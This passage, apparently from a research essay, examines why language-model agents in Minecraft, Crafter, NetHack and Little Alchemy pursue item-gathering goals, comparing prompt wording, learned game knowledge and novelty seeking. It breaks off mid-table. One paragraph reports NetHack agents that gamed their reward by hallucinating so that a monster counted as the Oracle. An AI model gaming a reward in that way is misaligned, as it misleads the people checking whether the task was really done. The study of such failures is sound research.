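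Wang and colleagues showed on a small scale how much depended on this feedback. Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, when people looked at its results and criticised them or divided a project into steps. GPT-4 could evidently write programs for building when someone could see what they produced, but it had not chosen these projects itself.

### Giving Voyager a builder's prompt

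In *VoyagerVision*, Smyth and Suglia (2025) gave the agent a different goal in the same game. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which accepts images, and supplied screenshots from the character's point of view. They also rewrote the curriculum prompt so that the player's goal was to build as many diverse things as possible and become the world's best Minecraft builder. They removed the bans on shelters and building, along with the line about rare resources and upgrades. Criterion 5 now called for structures that went a small step beyond earlier ones, and the sample answer became a pole of planks three blocks high.

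The agent did start to build, completing an average of 2.75 different structures in 12 runs of 50 iterations each. Of its building tasks, 39 percent succeeded. It kept gathering resources, but mainly for building. The structures were fairly simple, much like the poles, walls and pyramids that Smyth and Suglia assigned in a separate test. This is roughly what one would expect, since the prompt used a pole as its example and included advice to take small steps.

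The model, the images and the wording had all changed since the original Voyager, but two intermediate versions help separate their effects. Both used GPT-4o with the original aims and bans and only minor changes to the wording, but only one included screenshots. Each version had three runs of 30 iterations. Without screenshots, the agent made its wooden, stone and iron pickaxes after 11, 19 and 25 iterations on average. With screenshots, it took 9, 19 and 27. Two of the three runs reached iron in each version.

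GPT-4o with screenshots progressed through the pickaxe tiers under one prompt and built poles and pyramids under another. Smyth and Suglia had also rewritten the prompts for the critic and for the model that writes the programs, which could have affected the goals through the record of successes and failures. But the curriculum prompt is the most likely cause, because the agent gets its tasks from it.

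The new prompt favoured building about as heavily as the old one had favoured items, so the experiment doesn't show what GPT-4o would choose under neutral wording. The new prompt also required the agent to have at least 16 blocks of dirt for scaffolding before each building task, so the agent still had to spend some time collecting. Smyth and Suglia report results only for the building tasks, so we can't calculate what share of the agent's goals were still to acquire items.

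### Changing one sentence in a village

*Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), a report from the company Altera on large groups of language model agents in Minecraft, provides a neater comparison. In one set of experiments, 30 agents spent 20 minutes in a village. They all had the same personality and knew where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ore. They also shared a one-sentence "community goal", which was the only difference between the three types of village. In the ordinary village, the goal was to survive and create an efficient community. In the other two, it was to become a military society with advanced technology and strong defences, or an artistic village with thriving culture, architecture and art.

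Every five to ten seconds, each agent set itself a goal based on the community's goal and what the other agents were doing. Nobody assigned jobs. Ahn and colleagues afterwards used GPT-4o to infer each agent's role from its recent goals. The inferred roles in ordinary villages included farmers, miners, engineers, guards and blacksmiths. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones. The samples are small, with three simulations of each type of village, but the starting conditions were otherwise the same.

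The agents' descriptions of one another also affected their roles. When the researchers removed the component that supplied these descriptions, the roles became very similar and no longer lasted. Apparently, the information a model receives about its situation can change its goals as much as being told what to achieve.

However, the kinds of actions the agents took varied less than their roles. Artists mostly picked flowers, farmers gathered seeds and prepared the land, and guards crafted fences. Picking flowers and crafting fences both count as acquisitive in this report. A new role changed which items an agent sought and why, but the agent still spent a good deal of its time obtaining things.

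The interface was also partly responsible here. The prompt for choosing goals included a line in capital letters telling the agent it could not build. Ahn and colleagues explain that the agents lacked vision and spatial reasoning, which made building hard. Agents in the artist role, unable to build or sculpt, may have had few options besides flowers.

Ahn and colleagues also tested 25 agents that were too far apart to meet. After half an hour, the agents had collected an average of 17 different items each, and the best had 30 to 40. This accumulation was not spontaneous, because the instructions told the agents to explore and gather items.

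### Rewording preferences in NetHack

Wording also matters outside Minecraft. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) studied its effect in NetHack, a game where the player descends through a dungeon, fights monsters and collects gold and equipment. They used a language model, Meta's Llama 2, to compare pairs of short game messages, such as a notice that a door has opened, rather than to propose goals. For each pair, the model chose the message that better indicated good play.

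The researchers collected half a million of these pairs and trained a small network to give each message a score, *r*. Training adjusted the scores so that the probability of Llama 2 preferring message A to message B came as close as possible to

e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B)).

A separate agent then learned to play by trial and error, with the scores as its reward. The software ignored low scores and divided the others by a power of the number of times the message had already appeared in that game, so the reward for an event shrank each time it recurred. The prompt affected what the agent pursued by changing which events earned a reward.

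Klissarov and colleagues began with a prompt that named NetHack but gave no advice about it, then added one of three instructions. The first was to prefer agents that maximised their gold and never to favour fighting or descending. Agents trained with this instruction collected 106 percent more gold than agents trained with the plain prompt. The other two instructions ruled out any preference for collecting gold. The one favouring combat produced 150 percent more kills, and the one favouring descent took agents 17 percent deeper into the dungeon. A sentence or two was therefore enough to change how strongly an agent pursued gold.

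Even wording that nobody intended as guidance could matter. In one task, the game software gave a reward when the agent stood near the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward together with Llama 2's preferences learned to cheat. They stayed near the surface, killed and ate a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations, and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, which the software counted as success. The researchers then reworded the prompt but kept nearly the same meaning, for instance by calling the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions" and asking for a comment on uncertainty. Agents trained with the new prompt went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle.

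Voyager's goals were not necessarily as sensitive to wording as those of the NetHack agents. The NetHack agents trained for a very long time on a mixture of two rewards, so small differences in Llama 2's preferences had plenty of opportunity to grow. When the task was only to get a high score, the rewording made no significant difference.

The plain prompt is also evidence that wording does not explain everything. It did not mention gold, monsters or stairs, but Llama 2 first had to describe its knowledge of NetHack, including the goal of the game. Agents trained on Llama 2's preferences alone still scored well. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that the model could infer suitable goals by itself. Adding one sentence of hints to the prompt improved the scores considerably, so the agents benefited from both the model's knowledge and the hints.

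### Where the particular items come from

Voyager's curriculum prompt has a similar gap, since it never lists the sequence from wood to stone, iron and diamond. The only item it names as something to get is a wood log. The phrase "better materials" only helps a model that already knows stone tools are better than wooden ones. GPT-4 must have learned what comes after the log from somewhere else, probably from pretraining.

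The questions and answers usually came too late to fill this gap, at least for the early tools, even though their samples mention stone pickaxes and diamond ore. They entered the prompt only after the agent had completed 15 tasks, and each task takes at least one iteration. Voyager had a stone tool after 11 iterations on average, so it would usually have made one before the questions appeared.

AutoGPT, one of the agents that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, is further evidence that the details came from the model. It had no curriculum prompt. The researchers gave it the task "explore the world and get as many items as possible", and GPT-4 broke this down into smaller goals. There was no sample answer, no list of formats and no advice about upgrades. The published inventories for two of its three runs nevertheless include wooden, stone and iron pickaxes. (The third inventory contains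 no tools at all, although Wang and colleagues' summary credits all three runs with an iron tool.)

Defenders of the prompt explanation can accept all this and reply that the prompt determines the kind of goal, while the model's knowledge supplies the items. If a hotel guest asks the receptionist for a good restaurant, the receptionist's knowledge of the town explains which restaurant she recommends, but not why she recommends a restaurant rather than a museum. AutoGPT fits this account well, because its instructions were to get items. VoyagerVision also fits, since GPT-4o had the same general knowledge of Minecraft whether it was making pickaxes or pyramids.

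I think the prompt is the simplest explanation for Voyager's goals, because it encouraged collecting and restricted everything else enough to produce acquisitive goals from a model with no preference for them. This explanation is harder to apply to Project Sid's ordinary villages, where the community goal was to survive and create an efficient village. That goal didn't mention tools or resources, yet some agents became miners and blacksmiths anyway. The ban on building may have contributed, but something else probably did too, such as what the agents' model had learned about Minecraft villages from its training data, or the need for materials to survive for long in Minecraft.

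The prompt and gaming knowledge are also harder to separate than the reply suggests, because the people who write these prompts know the game. Wang and colleagues' advice to seek rare resources and better materials is much like what an experienced player would tell a beginner, and their core inventory is close to a list of what such a player would want first. When Smyth and Suglia adapted the original prompt for GPT-4o, they added a ninth criterion of the same kind, which said that making a crafting table should be one of the first goals because the player needs one to craft tools. Human gaming knowledge can thus reach a model through its instructions as well as its training data, and a researcher who strips a prompt of its advice also removes some of that knowledge.

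## The case that the structure of the world makes any novelty seeker accumulate

A player who has never heard of Minecraft and only wants to see new things can start by walking around and looking at hills, pigs and oceans. After a while the hills all look much alike, but the caves contain ores that she can't collect with her bare hands. She needs a pickaxe to find out what the ores do, and she needs wood to make the pickaxe. A few hours later she may be carrying much the same things as a player who followed a guide, although nobody told her to look for better tools.

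An agent that wants novelty first uses up whatever is new within easy reach. In an item-gated world, most of the remaining new experiences require items, so the agent has to obtain those items to keep finding new things. Better items give it access to more of the world, including the ingredients of still better items. On this argument, the agent keeps gathering and upgrading items even if it places no value on possessions themselves.

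The conclusion depends on what the agent counts as new. Our player could stay busy for years without tools if every arrangement of dirt counts, but she has to start climbing the tech tree almost at once if only new types of item count. In Voyager, GPT-4 worked from written descriptions, so it could easily notice a new item but could not see a new view. Anyone who defends this explanation has to describe how the agent perceives the world as well as how the world works.

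### Novelty search and empowerment

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) explains novelty search, the approach that Wang and colleagues claimed for Voyager's curriculum. An evolutionary program normally produces many variants of a solution and keeps those that score closest to a goal. Novelty search instead keeps the variants that behave in new ways.

Seeking novelty can work better than pursuing a goal directly, because the necessary steps often don't look like progress. In a Chinese finger trap, for example, you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them out. When Lehman and Stanley evolved programs to steer a robot through a maze, novelty search found successful ones in fewer attempts than a search that rewarded progress towards the end point.

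They also argue that novelty leads to complexity. There are only so many simple behaviours, so a search that keeps finding new behaviours must eventually find more complicated ones. In Minecraft, complicated behaviour mostly requires tools. But the maze had nothing to collect, and the search for novelty only took the robot to new places.

A related motive is empowerment. An agent that seeks empowerment prefers states from which it can bring about more outcomes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, define it, for a single step, as

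*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*S*; *A*).

Here *A* is the agent's action and *S* is what its sensors register afterwards. *I* is the mutual information between them, which measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S*. The maximum is over every way the agent could choose its actions, *p*(*a*), because empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. A character who can produce four results has 2 bits of empowerment. If a pickaxe raises the number to eight, the character has 3 bits.

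Outcomes the agent can't control add nothing. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) gives the example of slippery ice, where an agent might end up in any of several places but can't choose which. A novelty seeker, by contrast, can get stuck on random changes, such as the moving leaves in Du and colleagues' example.

A pure novelty seeker could throw away an iron pickaxe once it had seen everything the pickaxe gave access to, but an agent that seeks empowerment would keep it, since losing the pickaxe means losing options. Empowerment therefore gives a stronger reason to accumulate than novelty does, and one closer to the instrumental convergence argument. Salge and colleagues suggest that empowerment might unify several human drives, including accumulating money, becoming the leader of a gang and staying healthy.

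Even so, empowerment doesn't lead to hoarding in every world. In *Changing the Environment based on Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge and Polani (2013) put an empowerment-driven agent in a three-dimensional grid of blocks. The agent could pick up a block, place it elsewhere or destroy it, and it built structures. It could hardly have hoarded, since it could carry only one block at a time, but the experiment shows that the same motive can lead an agent to build when possessions add few options.

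### How much an inventory reveals

A small example shows why we can't tell where an agent's goals came from by looking at the items it ends up with. Suppose a world has five items, and the agent needs each one to make the next. At each level, the agent has ten possible actions, only one of which produces the item.

| Explorer | Average tries per item | Average tries for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random and may repeat failures | 10 | 50 |
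| Guesses at random but never repeats a failure | 5.5 | 27.5 |
| Knows the recipes | 1 | 5 |

All three explorers finish with the same five items, so no one could tell from the inventories alone which of them had read the recipes.

Speed is better evidence of prior knowledge. An explorer that guesses at random has one chance in 100,000 of making all five items in five tries, so an agent that does this almost certainly knew something beforehand. The order of the items is not evidence in a single chain, because only one order is possible. But if the five items did not depend on one another, they could be collected in 120 different orders, and an agent that followed the order in a popular guide would probably have learned it from somewhere.

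But the speed and order of an agent's progress show only what it knows. A novelty seeker that had memorised the recipes would also need just five tries, so the fact that Voyager got to stone tools quickly doesn't show why GPT-4 pursued them.

### Novelty seekers that had never read anything

If the argument is right, an agent doesn't need to have read about the game, so the natural test is an agent that can't read. Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, ran such agents in Crafter, the two-dimensional game in which Du and colleagues later tested Codex. Crafter is designed so that players need some items to get others. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace. The furnace requires stone, which the player can't mine without a wooden pickaxe.

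Hafner trained two agents that saw only images of the game and received no reward from it. One used RND (random network distillation), a method that rewards an agent for finding images unlike any it has seen. The other, Plan2Explore, learns a model of the game and plans towards situations from which it expects to learn the most. A third agent chose its actions at random. Hafner ran each method ten times, for a million steps per run. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which an agent did each thing listed at least once.

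| Achievement | Random actions | RND | Plan2Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 |
| Place a crafting table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 |
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 |

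The novelty seekers collected wood about twice as often as the random agent and made a wooden pickaxe roughly ten times as often. They had no language, prompt or human examples, so the structure of a world can lead an agent to make tools. Some of the difference may come from living longer, because a character that drinks regularly has more time to discover a recipe by chance.

The agents picked up saplings less often than the random agent did, so they did not collect more of everything. Hafner notes that agents without rewards may get bored of a task after doing it a few times and move on, which could explain the lower rate. An agent with a general habit of collecting would be less likely to stop.

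However, the effect is very small. The better of the two agents made a wooden pickaxe in only about one episode in thirty, and neither ever collected iron. A million steps was enough time to learn to make the pickaxe, because an agent that the game rewarded for achievements made one in 60 percent of episodes. Novelty does seem to push agents in the direction the argument predicts, but on its own it didn't push these two far. A desire for new things can't explain Voyager's rapid progress to iron tools without a good deal of knowledge as well.

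People are much better explorers. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), 26 children and 24 adults played a slightly simplified Crafter for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. They still gathered materials and made tools, although tools do not help a Crafter character survive. The adults got further than two types of novelty-seeking agent that had a million steps each.

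About three quarters of the children and half of the adults had played Minecraft. Having played it made no large difference to how well they did, which suggests that people can progress through a game like this without recalling Minecraft's usual order. But most of the participants had played some video game, and all of them presumably knew what an axe is for.

Lidayan and colleagues also scored how much of the map each player visited, separately from what the player achieved. The separate scores are useful because a novelty seeker could spend its time on either. NovelD, an agent rewarded for crossing from familiar situations into new ones, did about as well as the children on achievements but visited less of the map. In this world, its search for novelty seems to have favoured doing things over visiting new places. This is only a hint that it favoured items, because the achievements included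 eating and fighting as well as making tools.

Players with more achievements also scored higher on empowerment, but the calculation partly guarantees this result. Lidayan and colleagues described each state by the character's inventory, the object in front of it and any improvement in its health or other needs, but not by movement. They then added up empowerment over all states. Someone who collected many things would pass through many different inventories and tend to get a higher total, whatever the motive. The result therefore may not mean that people craft tools in order to have more options.

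### Why people combine things in Little Alchemy 2

A larger study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), separates motives more carefully. It analysed data from 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online, without pay or a set target. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make new ones, such as steam from water and fire. They keep every new element for later use. There are 720 elements, but only about 1.3 percent of the possible combinations produce anything.

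All progress in this game consists of getting more elements, so the study can't show whether people prefer acquiring things to other activities. It can show what guides their choice of which things to make. Brändle and colleagues compared two main motives. A player who wants to reduce uncertainty should favour elements that she has rarely used. They scored each element by

*U* = √(log *T* / (*t* + 1)),

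where *T* is the number of turns so far and *t* is the number of times the player has used the element. A player who seeks empowerment should favour combinations likely to produce elements with many further uses. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 other elements, while combining life with space makes an alien, which leads to only one.

Players don't know the recipes in advance, so the researchers estimated what someone might expect from a combination, using neural networks that started from word meanings and had learned part of the game's recipe list. Both motives helped predict what players chose, but empowerment had a larger effect (0.38) than uncertainty (0.22). Players were also more likely to continue after making an element with many uses.

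Part of this could be a preference for combinations that work, since a failed combination provides no empowerment. Brändle and colleagues therefore compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failed choices only with other failures. Empowerment still helped predict players' choices, though the effect was small. Players also tended to reuse elements they had just used, partly because the game's interface leaves those elements in the play area after a failure.

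The researchers then ran two smaller versions of the game with paid players. Both used the same recipes, but one replaced the names with nonsense words such as "Phrime" and scrambled the pictures. The 97 people with the meaningful version made 89 elements on average, while the 98 people with the scrambled version made 28. In the scrambled version, the researchers found no evidence that players favoured empowering elements.

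This result complicates the idea that structure is enough. Players of the scrambled version still accumulated elements, but they earned ten cents for each new one. The tree was the same in both versions, yet people aimed for its most useful parts only when they could guess what the elements were. The structure of a world makes a pickaxe worth having, but to want one before making it, an agent also needs some idea of what pickaxes do. It could have learned that from ordinary life or from text unrelated to games.

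### Whether language models seek novelty at all

The argument so far depends on a language model looking for new things when it is told to. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) gives some reason to doubt this. Four models played Little Alchemy 2 for 500 turns, with the rules, the current elements and the record of earlier attempts in the prompt. GPT-4o found 35 elements on average, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 found 25 and 9, compared with 42 for people. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, found 177.

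All the models except o1 gave almost no weight to empowerment. At low temperatures they often repeated combinations they had already tried, which is unexpected in a novelty seeker. Raising the temperature made them favour rarely used elements more, but not empowering ones. Much of their apparent exploration therefore came from randomness in word choice.

The models date from 2024, and Pan and colleagues found that o1 gave empowerment even more weight than people did, which suggests that not all language models share the weakness. However, Little Alchemy 2 is popular, and players share its recipes online, so o1 may have recalled some of the combinations. An agent following memorised recipes would also appear to value empowering elements.

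Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, arguing that current language model agents explore by random sampling rather than out of curiosity. A model in use is a fixed function that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A higher temperature changes how software samples the output, and a longer record of past events changes the input, but neither changes the function.

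On their account, a curious agent predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions and improves those predictions. It chooses actions because it expects to learn from them, and it keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context (the text the model can currently see). In an open-ended setting, it must also decide for itself what to investigate. Voyager is not curious by this standard. Its skill library grows with experience, but no part of the system checks predictions about the game, so it can't pick the task that would improve those predictions most.

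If this is right, prompting a model to seek novelty may not make it a novelty seeker. When asked for something new, GPT-4 might produce the kind of task that tends to appear in text about making progress in Minecraft. The goals would then come from recall, and the game's structure would matter only because it had influenced the people who wrote the text.

A defender could reply that a model's predictions do improve as its context fills with observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept this but say it isn't enough, because the expected improvement doesn't determine what the agent does next. For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, they conclude only that curiosity has not been demonstrated.

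The item-gating argument can still hold against much of this objection, because it doesn't depend on the model being curious. Novelty search needs a way to recognise that a behaviour is new, and Voyager's prompt listed the completed tasks and asked for diverse ones. A model that follows such an instruction will avoid repeats, whether or not it learns anything. Even the random guesser in the five-item world ends up with every item, but it never names the next tool as a goal and then works towards it. GPT-4 did this regularly, so chance alone can't explain its goals, but a model could do it by following instructions or by recalling what players do.

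### A world where the new things are places and people

Researchers could separate these possibilities by building two worlds that look the same at the start and let the agent chop wood, mine ore and craft tools. In one world, better tools would open up new regions and materials. In the other, they would open up nothing, and the agent would find new experiences by travelling to places it can reach without better tools and meeting inhabitants who all behave differently. The agents would receive the same prompt in both worlds, and the software would describe places and people in as much detail as items.

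| Source of the goals | World where tools open things up | World where places and people are new |
|---|---|---|
| A search for novelty | Keeps collecting and upgrading | Tries the items, then mostly travels and meets people |
| Recalled gaming habits | Keeps collecting and upgrading | Keeps collecting and upgrading |
| The wording of the prompt | Collects as much as the wording encourages | Collects about as much as in the other world |

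The prediction is about behaviour after the first hour or so, because even a pure novelty seeker would start by making a few tools in the second world. The tools themselves are new, and it would need time to discover that they don't give access to anything else. A model that has read about Minecraft might reasonably expect an iron pickaxe to be useful and take longer to give up. Researchers would therefore have to track the share of acquisitive goals over time. If the agent was still upgrading its armour long after upgrades had stopped giving access to anything, novelty would be a poor explanation.

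The second world should look like Minecraft but work differently. If it resembled a game about travel or conversation, a model that relied on gaming habits might also stop collecting, since players of those games do other things. The island that Cloos and colleagues used can't settle the question, because a novelty seeker and a model that had read about what people do with blocks might both stack towers there.

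## Tests in which the game's rules contradict what the model has learned

In an altered-rules test, researchers change a game's recipes or mechanics so that what a model learned in pretraining is wrong, and then let the model play. A model that plays from memory will make mistakes that it could have avoided by following the information in the game. Several research teams have changed recipes in this way, which takes less work than building two worlds that differ only in what their tools are good for.

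### What each explanation predicts

In one of the test worlds, a game resembling Minecraft, players get wood by cutting grass, dig diamonds out of ordinary stone with their bare hands, and need two diamonds to make a crafting table. The three explanations lead to different predictions about what an agent with a prompt like Voyager's will try to do there.

| Source of the goals | First goals | Goals after a long period of play |
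|---|---|---|
| Recalled gaming habits | A log from a tree, then a wooden pickaxe | The usual items in the usual order, despite the failures |
| The wording of the prompt | Whatever the wording mentions, such as a wood log | Still items, but mostly ones that the software has recorded as successes |
| A search for novelty in an item-gated world | Anything new within reach | Items that give access to more under the new recipes, such as diamonds for a table |

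The early goals reveal little, because any sensible player who didn't know about the changes would start with a tree. The later goals are more informative, but progress in the altered game still depends on items, so all three explanations predict that the agent will keep collecting something. New recipes can therefore help show where a model gets the idea of a particular item, but not why it prefers goals involving items to goals involving bridges or oceans.

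A model can also adapt its methods but keep its old goals, for example by working out the new ingredients of an iron pickaxe and making one anyway.

### Voyager with altered recipes

Yu and Lu (2024), in *ADAM*, ran this test on Voyager itself. They removed some links between items in Minecraft's tech tree and added others. Voyager, using a January 2024 version of GPT-4, then played three times with the normal recipes and three times with the altered ones, for up to 200 steps per run.

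Yu and Lu compared it with their own agent, ADAM, which has to discover what its actions do. They wrote 41 actions, such as gathering logs and crafting planks, and replaced their names with letters. To investigate an action, the software starts several copies of the game in which the character already holds every item ADAM has come across. It performs the action and records which items disappear and which appear. GPT-4 then guesses what the action requires.

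ADAM checks the guess by removing one item at a time. If GPT-4 guesses that planks require a log and a crafting table, for example, ADAM repeats the action without the table. The planks still appear, so the table isn't necessary. They never appear without the log, so ADAM records that planks depend on logs. Once it has worked out how to get a target item, it starts again with an empty inventory and makes the item.

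The table gives the average number of steps each agent needed, and how many of its three runs succeeded.

| Agent | Recipes | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Normal | 8 (3 of 3) | 10 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 113 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager | Altered | 95 (2 of 3) | 152 (2 of 3) | never | never |
| AutoGPT | Normal | 49 (2 of 3) | 103 (2 of 3) | never | never |
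| AutoGPT | Altered | 82 (2 of 3) | 124 (1 of 3) | never | never |
| ADAM | Normal | 23 (3 of 3) | 33 (3 of 3) | 53 (3 of 3) | 68 (3 of 3) |
| ADAM | Altered | 28 (3 of 3) | 52 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 109 (2 of 3) |

With normal recipes, Voyager progressed about as fast as it had for Wang and colleagues and made its first tools far sooner than AutoGPT did. With the altered recipes, it lost that lead, taking about 12 times as long to make a wooden tool and 15 times as long to make a stone one. These averages seem to leave out the failed runs, so they probably understate the difference.

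A harder tech tree can't explain all of this, because ADAM, which has to work out the recipes in either version of the game, took at most 1.8 times as long with the altered ones. Reflexion, another agent in the comparison, needed about 120 steps to make a stone tool in both versions. Yu and Lu had connected Reflexion and AutoGPT to ADAM's software for trying out actions, so these agents probably depended less on remembered recipes. Voyager's speed in the ordinary game seems to have come largely from what GPT-4 had already learned about crafting.

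### Old recipes in the error messages

The size of the slowdown is less reliable, partly because there were only three runs of each kind. Yu and Lu also kept Voyager's messages about missing ingredients in the altered game, and they acknowledge that these messages might not match the new recipes. GPT-4 could therefore have received an old recipe as if it were a new observation from the game. Such messages would also have slowed a person who had never heard of Minecraft, so part of the slowdown may reflect bad information rather than memory.

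Yu and Lu also ran a guided version of Voyager, in which they added target items such as diamonds to the curriculum. With altered recipes, it needed 108 steps to make a wooden tool. Only one of its runs produced a stone tool, and none produced an iron one. Adding the right goals did not help, which suggests that Voyager's difficulty was crafting items rather than choosing goals.

We can't check this against the goals themselves, because Yu and Lu report which items Voyager obtained but not which tasks GPT-4 proposed. If a run never produced an iron tool, the results are consistent with several explanations. GPT-4 might have kept proposing an iron pickaxe, which would be hard to explain without recall. It might have given up on crafting and proposed fishing instead, since the prompt included an instruction to avoid tasks that were too hard. Or it might have noticed what the new recipes made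 possible and pursued that, but too slowly to succeed within 200 steps.

ADAM's success doesn't help much to answer this question either. It tries the actions available to it, and each new item makes more actions available, so it doesn't need to decide what is worth pursuing. Besides moving around, it has only 41 actions, all of which gather, craft or smelt something. ADAM does show that an agent can climb an unfamiliar tech tree by experiment, but Yu and Lu designed it to do that.

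ADAM could also run its experiments with items it had not yet earned in that copy of the game, an advantage that Voyager lacked. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) criticize this shortcut in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*. They tested a version of ADAM that always started with an empty inventory, and measured how many of 67 items it had the right requirements for. It got about 60 percent right with a capable set of controls and about 10 percent with a clumsier set. They had to adapt ADAM for this test, so it isn't a repeat of the original experiment, but the results suggest that the free items mattered.

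### Crafter with different rules

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) alters Crafter rather than Minecraft. It can change the terrain, the rules of survival, and the task dependencies, meaning what a player must have before collecting, placing or making something. In the terrain world, coal lies in grassland. In the survival world, cows shoot arrows and the player can eat zombies. In the world with altered task dependencies, grass contains wood, stone contains diamonds, and trees yield stone, but only to a player with an iron pickaxe. The software checks that all 22 of Crafter's achievements remain possible in every world.

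GPT-4 had already learned a good deal about the ordinary game and correctly answered 81 percent of 72 multiple-choice questions about it. Tang and colleagues then used GPT-4 to run several kinds of agent. ReAct alternates between brief reasoning and single actions. The Skill Library agent, a simplified relative of Voyager, proposes a task, plans how to do it and stores the plans that succeed. Induction from Reflection adds a step in which the model writes down any rules it has inferred.

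For comparison, they trained DreamerV3, which learns by trial and error and has no language model, for a million steps in each world. The table shows the average reward per episode. Agents earned one point for each achievement, and their reward rose or fell by a tenth of a point for each point of health they gained or lost.

| World | ReAct | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection | DreamerV3 |
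|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 7.7 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Altered terrain | 7.4 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Altered survival rules | 6.4 | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Altered task dependencies | 5.0 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| All three altered | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |

New terrain and new survival rules only slightly reduced the performance of the agents that used GPT-4. New task dependencies reduced it much more, especially for the Skill Library agent. DreamerV3's results suggest that the altered worlds were also inherently harder, but skilled Crafter players still earned 16 to 18 points in them after five episodes of practice.

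The Skill Library agent did badly partly because it stored its mistakes. One of its saved plans for collecting wood was to find a tree and mine it. Trees in that world don't give wood, and Tang and colleagues infer that the agent got its wood from grass it mined by accident on the way. Because the agent ended up with wood, the software saved the plan as a success, and the agent could use it again. Voyager's skill library also keeps whatever the critic approves, so it might have had the same problem in Yu and Lu's altered game.

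GPT-4 sometimes had the relevant facts and still didn't use them. After one failure, it wrote that a table requires two diamonds, but its new plan was to cut grass for more wood and place the table. It tended not to try mining diamonds without an iron pickaxe, so it missed the chance to learn that bare hands were enough. Once, the agent mined a diamond by accident and received coal, but GPT-4 wrote down the rule that mining a diamond yields a diamond.

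Rules supplied in the prompt could raise or lower the reward. In a world with altered survival rules and task dependencies, giving ReAct the correct rules raised its reward from 1.5 to 4.9. Tang and colleagues also gave ReAct the rules of ordinary Crafter. This made almost no difference in the ordinary game, but in the world with altered task dependencies the reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8. Since outdated rules lowered the reward this much, Voyager's outdated error messages may well explain a good part of its slowdown.

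An agent can keep following old rules without ever having read about them. When Tang and colleagues put a DreamerV3 agent trained only in ordinary Crafter into the version with altered task dependencies, it earned 3.0 points, compared with 8.8 for one trained in that version. Following the old rules is evidence that an agent learned them somewhere, but doesn't by itself show that it learned them from text.

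### Which goals the Mars agents could choose

The Skill Library agent proposes its own tasks, and its instructions repeat Voyager's aims of discovering diverse things and becoming the best player, but it must pick each task from a list of Crafter's 22 achievements. By my count, 12 of these are acquisitive, such as collecting iron or making a stone sword. The others include placing a plant, killing a skeleton, drinking and waking up after sleeping.

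This was a reasonable opportunity to study how the agent chooses goals, because an agent that kept failing to make tools could have turned to plants and skeletons instead. Tang and colleagues report how often it unlocked each achievement, but not how often it proposed each one, and the two can differ a great deal. The agent collected diamonds more often in the world with altered task dependencies than in ordinary Crafter. It may not have proposed collecting them more often, since a player in that world can dig diamonds out of stone by hand.

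The agent's prompt also described the game as "counter-commonsense" and included a warning that some mechanics differed from Minecraft's. If a model recited Minecraft's order of progress despite this warning, that would be stronger evidence for recall than if it did so without one. But the mention of Minecraft could itself have led the agent to recall that game's recipes.

Tang and colleagues also ran ELLM, Du and colleagues' method of rewarding an agent for doing what a language model suggests. ELLM earned 5.0 points in ordinary Crafter, 3.3 with altered task dependencies and 1.0 with all three kinds of change. DreamerV3, which doesn't use a language model, lost a smaller share of its reward in both altered versions. We would expect this if the language model kept suggesting goals suited to the ordinary game, but the evidence is indirect because the results include only the rewards, not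 the suggestions.

### Correcting the model from outside

The Mars results raise the question of whether a model can correct its mistakes about recipes if it gets enough feedback. Lee and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, in a text version of Minecraft where every valid instruction works, so poor control of the character couldn't affect the results. For some items, they changed the ingredients, the action that produces the item (mining, crafting or smelting), or both. The only feedback the agent received was whether each attempt had succeeded.

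Their own agent, XENON, keeps its recipes in a list outside the model. At the start, the model fills in most of the list from memory. When every possible action has failed repeatedly for an item, the software discards the item's recipe and creates a new one based on the recipes of the three already obtained items with the most similar names. If the item still can't be made after several revisions, the model may have made it up, so the software stops treating it as an ingredient of anything else.

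Lee and colleagues then replaced parts of this method with requests for the model to correct itself. The table shows the percentage of 67 items for which the agent had the correct requirements after 3,000 steps.

| Who corrects the agent's knowledge | Normal rules | Altered ingredients | Altered actions | Both altered |
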